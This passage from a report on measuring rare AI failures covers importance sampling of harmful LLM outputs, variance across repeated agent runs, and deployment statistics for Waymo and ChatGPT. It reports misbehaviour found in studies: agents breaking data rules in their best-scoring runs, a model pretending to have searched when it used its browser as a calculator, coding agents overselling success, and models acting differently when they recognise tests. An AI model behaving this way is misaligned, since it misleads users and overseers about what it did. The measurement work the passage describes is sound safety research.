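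Counting only one particular sentence as harmful is a narrow definition, since a model can give the same information in many other words. Jones and colleagues therefore also sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked each answer for a key term. The error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. But an estimate based on 100 answers can't fall between 0 and 1%, which leaves less room for large errors.

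The forecast can fail if the test set is too small for its ten highest scores to lie in the tail, or if those ten are unusual by chance. It can also fail if the scores follow one of the other two extreme-value shapes. For instance, if some safeguard kept every elicitation probability below 1%, a rising straight line would eventually exceed that limit. The method also assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, which is unlikely when attackers change their questions in response to the answers. A rare type of query that is missing from the test set causes the same problem as the burst pipe in the cooling plant, because the ten highest scores give no information about it.

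### Sampling rarer outputs

Forecasts across queries still need an accurate probability for each test query. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) estimate the probabilities of rare outputs without building an altered model. They start with one output, cut it at a random point and have the model rewrite the rest. They then accept or reject the new version using a rule that favours high scores for the property of interest. Repeating this many times produces a chain of increasingly unusual texts. To recover the probabilities under the original model, they combine chains that favour high scores to different degrees.

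Dorman and colleagues applied the method to a small model that writes children's stories, to estimate how often its text is very hard to read. For comparison, they drew about 4.2 million plain samples, using as many tokens in total as the chains did. The chains gave estimates for texts orders of magnitude rarer than plain sampling could measure. But successive texts in a chain resemble each other, so the chain can take a long time to cover all the possibilities. Doubling the length of the chains changed some estimates in the far tail by nearly their full size. Dorman and colleagues consider these estimates reliable only to the right order of magnitude.

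Reading difficulty rises gradually, so the chain can move towards difficult text in small steps. A judge that answers only yes or no gives no such guidance until a harmful text appears, and Dorman and colleagues say such cases need a smoother substitute score. In a comparison in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026), the chains found no examples of events with verified probabilities below about 1 in 100,000.

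Yang and colleagues instead train an altered copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. Unlike Angell and colleagues' method, this doesn't need examples of the event to start with. They tested it on two small models and more than 300 events whose probabilities they could establish independently, some as low as one in a billion. For events that depend on particular tokens and have a probability below one in 10 million, it was over 800 times more efficient than plain sampling, even counting the training. On the smaller model, GPT-2 Small, 95% of estimates made with 128 samples were off by a factor of about 16 or less. That is accurate enough to tell one in a million from one in a billion, but not to confirm that a safety measure has halved the risk.

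In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) measured how often a model trained to write secure code still wrote an insecure version. In their main example, 2,000 plain rollouts usually contained no failure, and it took a few hundred thousand to confirm that the training had helped. Their method samples from an altered model in which failures are common, then estimates the original model's failure rate from how quickly failures become rarer as the alteration weakens. With 1,024 labelled rollouts for each altered model, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rate from plain sampling. The study also shows how an altered model can give a precise but wrong answer.

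Reweighting the same rollouts worked well for short expressions, where each failure had only one form. For one longer program with a failure rate of 1.2 in 10,000, its estimate was 77 times too low, with a 95% interval from 50 to 122 times too low. The altered model had produced none of the failing programs found in the plain sample. The extrapolated estimate was 31% too high in this case, but about eight times too low for another program.

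### Repeated runs of agents

Testing an agent takes longer than testing a single answer, so researchers usually repeat each task only a few times. One of the largest studies is *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* by Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), which ran 500 programming tasks ten times each for 12 combinations of model, software and settings, or 60,000 runs in total. The share of tasks solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical passes through the tasks.

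The tasks also differed greatly in difficulty. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt and 15.5% on all five attempts. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, it would have solved about 0.5% on all five. An average failure rate can therefore hide tasks on which the agent nearly always fails.

*AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tests agents on aircraft emergency procedures, ran each of 73 tasks three times with each of 12 models. In 30.6% of model-task pairs, the agent succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Agents that left out a required step often carried it out in another run of the same task. One successful run is therefore weak evidence that the agent will follow the procedure next time.

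In the most in-depth of these studies, *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents a single task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. They ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. In 10 of the 312 runs (3.2%), including the seven with the highest scores, the delivered program broke the rules on using data. At that rate, the chance of seeing no violation is about 91% in three runs and about 18% in 52.

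This failure is also more likely to reach the user than to occur in any single run. If someone runs the agent three times and keeps the highest-scoring run, there is a 9% chance that at least one of the three broke the rules, and when one did, it will often be the one they keep. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka recommend checking the runs for violations before choosing one.

None of these studies was designed to measure the rate of catastrophes, and failing to solve a programming task isn't a catastrophe. But their sizes show how rare a failure such designs could detect. The table gives the upper limit on the failure rate for one agent or model if a particular failure never occurred. At 95% confidence, this limit is about 3/n for n rollouts.

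| Study | Runs per task or request | Limit on p for one task | Tasks or requests | Limit on the average p over all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AeroCopilotBench* | 3 | 63% | 73 | 1.4% |
| Bjarnason and colleagues | 10 | 26% | 500 | 0.06% |
| Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka | 52 | 5.6% | 1 | 5.6% |
| Angell and colleagues | 10,000 | 0.03% | 313 | 0.0001% |

Tests by AI developers fall within the same range. Reichherzer and colleagues cite one in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini never misgraded in 2,800 rollouts, which limits p to about 0.11%. At τ = 0.01, the CVaR could still be as high as 0.11B.

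The last column of the table covers only the tasks in each test. Extending it to other tasks requires many different tasks, not just many runs. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give the variance of an average score from M randomly chosen tasks with N runs each:

(variance between tasks + variance between runs of a task/N)/M

More runs reduce only the second term. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports typical variances for one agent on 87 tasks, 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs. If the tasks were a random sample, the standard error would be 4.6 percentage points with one run per task, and more runs could not reduce it below 4.1.

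The difference is much greater for rare failures. Suppose an agent always fails on one task in 100 and never on the others. A test of 50 random tasks misses the problem 61% of the time, even if each task is run 1,000 times. A test of 300 random tasks, each run once, misses it 5% of the time.

All these limits also assume that the agent stays the same from run to run. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, one agent's results varied between repeats on 25.3% of the 87 tasks. When 50 of those tasks were run again with the same configuration, results varied on 23 of them (46.0%). If the 50 had been chosen at random, about 13 would have been expected to vary. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka point out that the company hosting a model can change its software or the load on its servers without notice. A batch of runs without failures from last month may therefore describe a slightly different system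 from the current one.

### Importance sampling over many turns

Angell and colleagues tested only single answers, but they propose an extension to conversations. A simulated user replies to the altered model, and the weight of the conversation is the product of the weights of the model's turns. The user's replies don't affect the weight, because the same simulated user would answer the original model. This estimates the failure probability with that simulated user, who may behave differently from real users.

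The main difficulty is that the weights grow with length, as with the walking robot, and Yang and colleagues describe the same problem in language models. Even if the mean square of each token's weight is only 1.01, changing tokens that have nothing to do with the failure multiplies the number of samples needed by about 7 over a 200-token answer, and by more than 400 million over ten such answers. Models that write out their reasoning before answering have the same problem within a single turn, because the weight includes every token of the reasoning even if the judge reads only the answer.

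For single answers, Angell and colleagues can limit the growth by letting the altered model write only the beginning and the original model write the rest, so that the remaining tokens have a weight of exactly 1. This suits requests where the first few words largely determine whether the model refuses. An agent may make its harmful decision at any step, so the tester would have to know when to switch to the altered model and back. Feng and colleagues could identify the critical moments in traffic from the positions and speeds of the cars, but an agent's task has no equally obvious measure of danger.

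Without such a measure, the tester can repeat the task many times, but it takes about 30,000 runs without a failure to put an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on p. In one comparison by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, a run of their task cost $0.08 with one agent and $1.86 with another on the same model. At those rates, testing a single task would cost between $2,400 and $56,000.

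## Records from deployed systems

Once a system is in use, its customers generate the rollouts, so nobody has to pay for test runs. A large fleet or a popular chatbot can complete more runs in a week than any laboratory could afford. The inputs come from real use, and failures do real damage. Records of use also avoid a problem with language models, which may behave differently if they recognise a test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a model sort records of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 into tests and real use. The sorting model labelled at least 98.9% of the conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of the real conversations.

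Deployed systems allow less control than simulations. Nobody can restart a real car from a chosen state, many cars share the same faults, and the developer changes the software while analysts are still counting failures.

### Miles needed to match human drivers

In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars must travel to show that they are safe. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/n rule, a fleet needs to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

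This is a minimum, because it assumes a perfect record. If the fleet's death rate equals the human rate, estimating it to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles. If the fleet's true rate is 20% below the human rate, it must drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that its rate is lower. If its rate is only 5% lower, the same chance requires 215 billion miles.

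Large improvements are easier to prove, but the report's formula is unreliable for them because it uses a normal approximation. For a death rate 80% below the human one, the formula gives 177 million miles, fewer than the 275 million required even for a record with no deaths. An exact calculation gives about 580 million.

Kalra (2016) points out in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that 10,000 cars could drive the first 275 million miles in six weeks, and concludes that widespread deployment will be the true test. But the public then takes the risk before the evidence is available, and the 8.8-billion-mile estimate includes 96 deaths.

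### A driverless fleet after 271 million miles

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where it drives most. Its published percentages imply that its cars had 3 crashes with a serious injury or a death, where human drivers would have had about 58. For crashes with any injury, the figures are 183 and 1,024. The table breaks the crashes down by type and includes them regardless of fault.

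| Crash type | Airbag crashes, human benchmark | Airbag crashes, Waymo | Injury crashes, human benchmark | Injury crashes, Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 241 | 12 | 404 | 15 |
| Single vehicle | 54 | 0 | 72 | 2 |
| Front to rear | 57 | 34 | 169 | 88 |
| Secondary (after another crash) | 30 | 19 | 55 | 23 |
| Sideways contact | 23 | 3 | 68 | 12 |
| Head-on | 13 | 9 | not listed | not listed |
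| Pedestrian | not listed | not listed | 93 | 7 |
| Cyclist | not listed | not listed | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcycle | not listed | not listed | 43 | 8 |

All these differences are statistically significant except those for head-on and secondary airbag crashes. The secondary result is borderline, since 19 crashes are compatible with an expected number of up to 29.7. The head-on result is much less clear. If Waymo's true head-on rate is about 30% below the human one, Waymo will need around 1.2 billion miles for an 80% chance of showing it, which would take another four and a half years at 4 million miles a week.

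A large percentage reduction can rest on little evidence. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. At the human rate, about 10 such crashes would be expected in Los Angeles, and the chance of seeing none would be about one in 20,000. In Austin, 3.6 would be expected, with a 3% chance of none. For Atlanta, Waymo put the expected number at only 1.2 in an earlier update, so a fleet that crashed at the human rate would have had no serious crashes there 30% of the time.

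Waymo counts fatal crashes among the serious ones but doesn't report them separately, because they are still too rare for a significant result at its current mileage. At RAND's national rate, about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles, so even driving that far without a death would fall just short of the minimum needed to show a lower rate. A single death would raise that minimum to about 435 million miles. The national rate is only a rough guide here, since it includes freeways and country roads.

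The human benchmark is also uncertain because police records omit many minor crashes. Waymo raises its benchmark for injury crashes on the assumption that 32% go unreported. Without this correction, its reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to 74%, which is still large. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large difference, with 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million Waymo miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

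### Harmful behaviour in production traffic

AI developers have begun to publish similar rates for chatbots and agents, but with different denominators. The table converts them all to events per 100,000.

| Source | Behaviour | Rate per 100,000 | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | Lying about the use of tools | 207 | answers |
| Williams and colleagues | Forbidden content on extremism | 4.6 | answers |
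| Williams and colleagues | Forbidden content on self-harm | 3.7 | answers |
| *Who's in Charge?* | Actual distortion of a user's view of reality | 48 | conversations |
| *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* | Severe overselling of success | 1,800 | sessions |

Williams and colleagues used about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 from two weeks in March 2026. Another OpenAI model graded the final answer in each. The sample excludes business customers, users who don't share their data, programming agents and conversations with attached files, so the rates may not hold for them.

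*Who's in Charge?* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 45 to 52 for its rate. About 1.5 million independent conversations would produce an interval of that width. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used AI judges on 8,600 transcripts of real programming sessions, some from a public collection and some internal. A session is the closest of these units to a rollout because it covers a whole piece of work.

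A rate can differ several times over depending on whether it is counted per user or per message. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, while 0.01% of messages contain such signs. These figures describe users, not the model's errors, but a rate of harmful answers would also depend on the unit counted.

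### Missed cases and false alarms

All these rates depend on a detector. If it flags a share f of answers, catches a share s of the harmful ones and wrongly flags a share a of the harmless ones, the true rate is

p = (f − a)/(s − a)

Suppose a classifier flags 4 answers in 100,000 as harmful. If it never raises a false alarm but catches only half the harmful answers, the true rate is 8 in 100,000. If it wrongly flags 4 harmless answers in 100,000, the true rate could be zero. More traffic narrows the confidence interval around the flagged rate but doesn't reduce the rate of missed harmful answers or false alarms.

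OpenAI says it has to accept some false alarms from its detector to find a useful share of real cases. Measuring that share is hard because someone has to look for harmful answers among those the detector passed. If 4 in 100,000 of the passed answers are harmful, a random check of 10,000 has only a one-in-three chance of containing any. Reviewers may also disagree about what they find. When clinicians judged whether ChatGPT's answers on mental health were acceptable, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time.

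A detector built for known faults can also miss new kinds. Williams and colleagues therefore used an automated audit to search the GPT-5.4 conversations for unlisted kinds of misbehaviour. It found none, so they conclude that no new kind occurs in more than about 1 in 35,000 answers. The 3/n rule alone would give a limit of 1 in 233,000. Their limit is looser because they assume that a new kind must appear ten times before the audit flags it, and because they allow for up to ten new kinds at once. If the audit detected only half the examples of a new kind and still had to detect ten before flagging it, the limit would double.

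OpenAI also looks for problems it hasn't listed by having AI judges search for conversations in which the user becomes more upset, then asking whether ChatGPT contributed. This can find harm that nobody thought to define, but it can miss invented facts, because a user who believes one has no reason to become upset.

### Updates and changing conditions

Data pooled from several software versions describe the versions' average performance, weighted by use. Waymo says it pools its releases because splitting the miles would leave too few crashes to compare, and because most of the miles are recent, since the fleet has grown. The pooled data are a reasonable measure of the fleet's effect so far, but weaker evidence about the next release, which Waymo assesses by separate methods before deploying it.

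Restarting the count with each release would require a lot of driving. At the human benchmark of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, a new version needs about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it is no worse than human drivers. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week covers that in three and a half weeks. To show the same for deaths, it would have to run one version for 69 weeks without a death. Anyone who needs an answer sooner has to assume that the new version resembles the old one, which can't be justified from the crash record.

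A language model's failure rate can change quickly from one version to the next. GPT-5.1 had a new fault that Williams and colleagues call calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for information. No amount of data from GPT-5, the previous version, would have revealed this fault. Its rate was 11 per 100,000 answers in GPT-5.2 and 35 per 100,000 in GPT-5.4.

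Before looking at the real figures for GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues predicted them by having the new model answer the last message in old conversations. For calculator hacking, they predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000, about a twentieth of the real rate. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real software environments, and only a small part to changes in what users asked.

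A deployed system can change even within a single release. For the typical category of misbehaviour, the rate varied more from week to week within one release than between neighbouring releases. Changes to OpenAI's standing instructions to the model may explain some of that weekly variation.

A car's crash rate depends on where it drives as well as on its software. The human benchmark for injury crashes is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so the rate of a fleet that always matched local drivers would more than triple if it moved from Phoenix to San Francisco. Human benchmarks also change over time. Kalra and Paddock note that American road deaths fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013.

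### Failures that share a cause

Copies of the same software have the same faults. If a map error leads one car into a barrier, it may do the same to the next ten. The failures then come in clusters, and a confidence interval computed as if they were independent is too narrow.

Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations, 100 of which contain a failure. If the failures are independent, the 95% interval for the rate is 81 to 122 per million. Now suppose the failures came from five faults, each of which caused 20 failures before the developer fixed it. Only the faults are independent, so the interval has to be calculated from a count of five. That interval is 1.6 to 11.7 faults, and multiplying by 20 gives 32 to 233 failures per million. The estimate is still 100, but the interval is about five times as wide.

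In terms of precision, the million conversations are worth only about 50,000 independent ones. In general, the effective number is the raw number divided by

(average squared cluster size)/(average cluster size)

which is 20 here. Unequal clusters do more damage. If one fault had caused 81 of the failures and the other 19 had separate causes, the divisor would be about 66.

Clustering also weakens the evidence from a record with no failures. Without clustering, a million conversations with no failure put the failure rate below 3 per million. If each fault would cause 20 failures, the same record only puts the rate of faults below 3 per million conversations, so the upper limit on the failure rate is 60 per million. The cluster size must be estimated from earlier faults, because a record with no failures has no clusters to measure.

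Events also cluster by user. If the average ChatGPT user sent 35 messages a week, OpenAI's two figures for psychosis and mania would imply five flagged messages per flagged user. If each affected user in *Who's in Charge?* accounted for four affected conversations, the correct interval would be about twice as wide as the published one. RAND's calculation leaves out a smaller clustering effect because it treats deaths as independent, although one crash can kill several people.

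### What a CVaR would require

None of these records gives a CVaR, because they count events per mile, per answer or per user. Computing a CVaR requires the total cost of each rollout, and therefore a rule for where a rollout starts and ends.

That rule can change the result greatly. Suppose that Waymo's average trip is 5 miles and that an injury crash costs $100,000 on average, with no other costs and no discounting. If each trip is a rollout, the record has 54 million rollouts with a mean cost of $0.34. Crashes are far rarer than one trip in 100, so at τ = 0.01 the CVaR is the mean divided by τ, or $34. If each rollout is instead a year of one car's driving, assumed to be 50,000 miles, the record has about 5,400 rollouts, and roughly 3% of them include an injury crash. The worst 1% of rollouts then all include a crash, so the CVaR is at least $100,000. Calculating it exactly requires the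 cost of each crash, because only the most expensive ones count.

American federal crash reports don't give the full cost of a crash, because they record the worst injury but not the number of people hurt. This difference is easy to overlook. The 841 avoided injuries in the headline of Loupia (2026), *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, are actually avoided crashes with injuries. Insurance claims come closer to measuring cost, because each has an amount attached, but the insurer Swiss Re's comparisons of Waymo with human drivers, as Waymo summarises them, give only how often people made claims.

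Discounting also requires recording when each cost occurred. Some discounting may be appropriate for a machine that runs for years, but it would make little sense for a short taxi ride.

For a chatbot, even the probability that a conversation contains a faulty answer is hard to estimate from the rate of faulty answers. If 35 answers in 100,000 are faulty and every conversation has ten answers, the share of conversations with a faulty answer could be between 0.035% and 0.35%, depending on how the faulty answers cluster. Much of the harm also happens after the conversation ends, when someone acts on the answer.

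To calculate a CVaR from use, an operator would need to record:

- the start and end of every rollout, including the harmless ones, with the starting conditions and the software version;
- the amount and time of each cost, including injuries and claims that come to light later;
- the cause of each failure, so that failures from the same fault can form one cluster;
- the results of human checks on a random sample of rollouts that the detector passed.

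The operator could then choose γ and τ, calculate the discounted cost of each rollout and apply the same estimator as for simulated rollouts. The operator would resample whole clusters instead of single rollouts to get the confidence interval. The result would apply to the mixture of starting conditions and software versions in the record, so to forecast for a new city or release, the operator would still need to argue that the old costs apply there.
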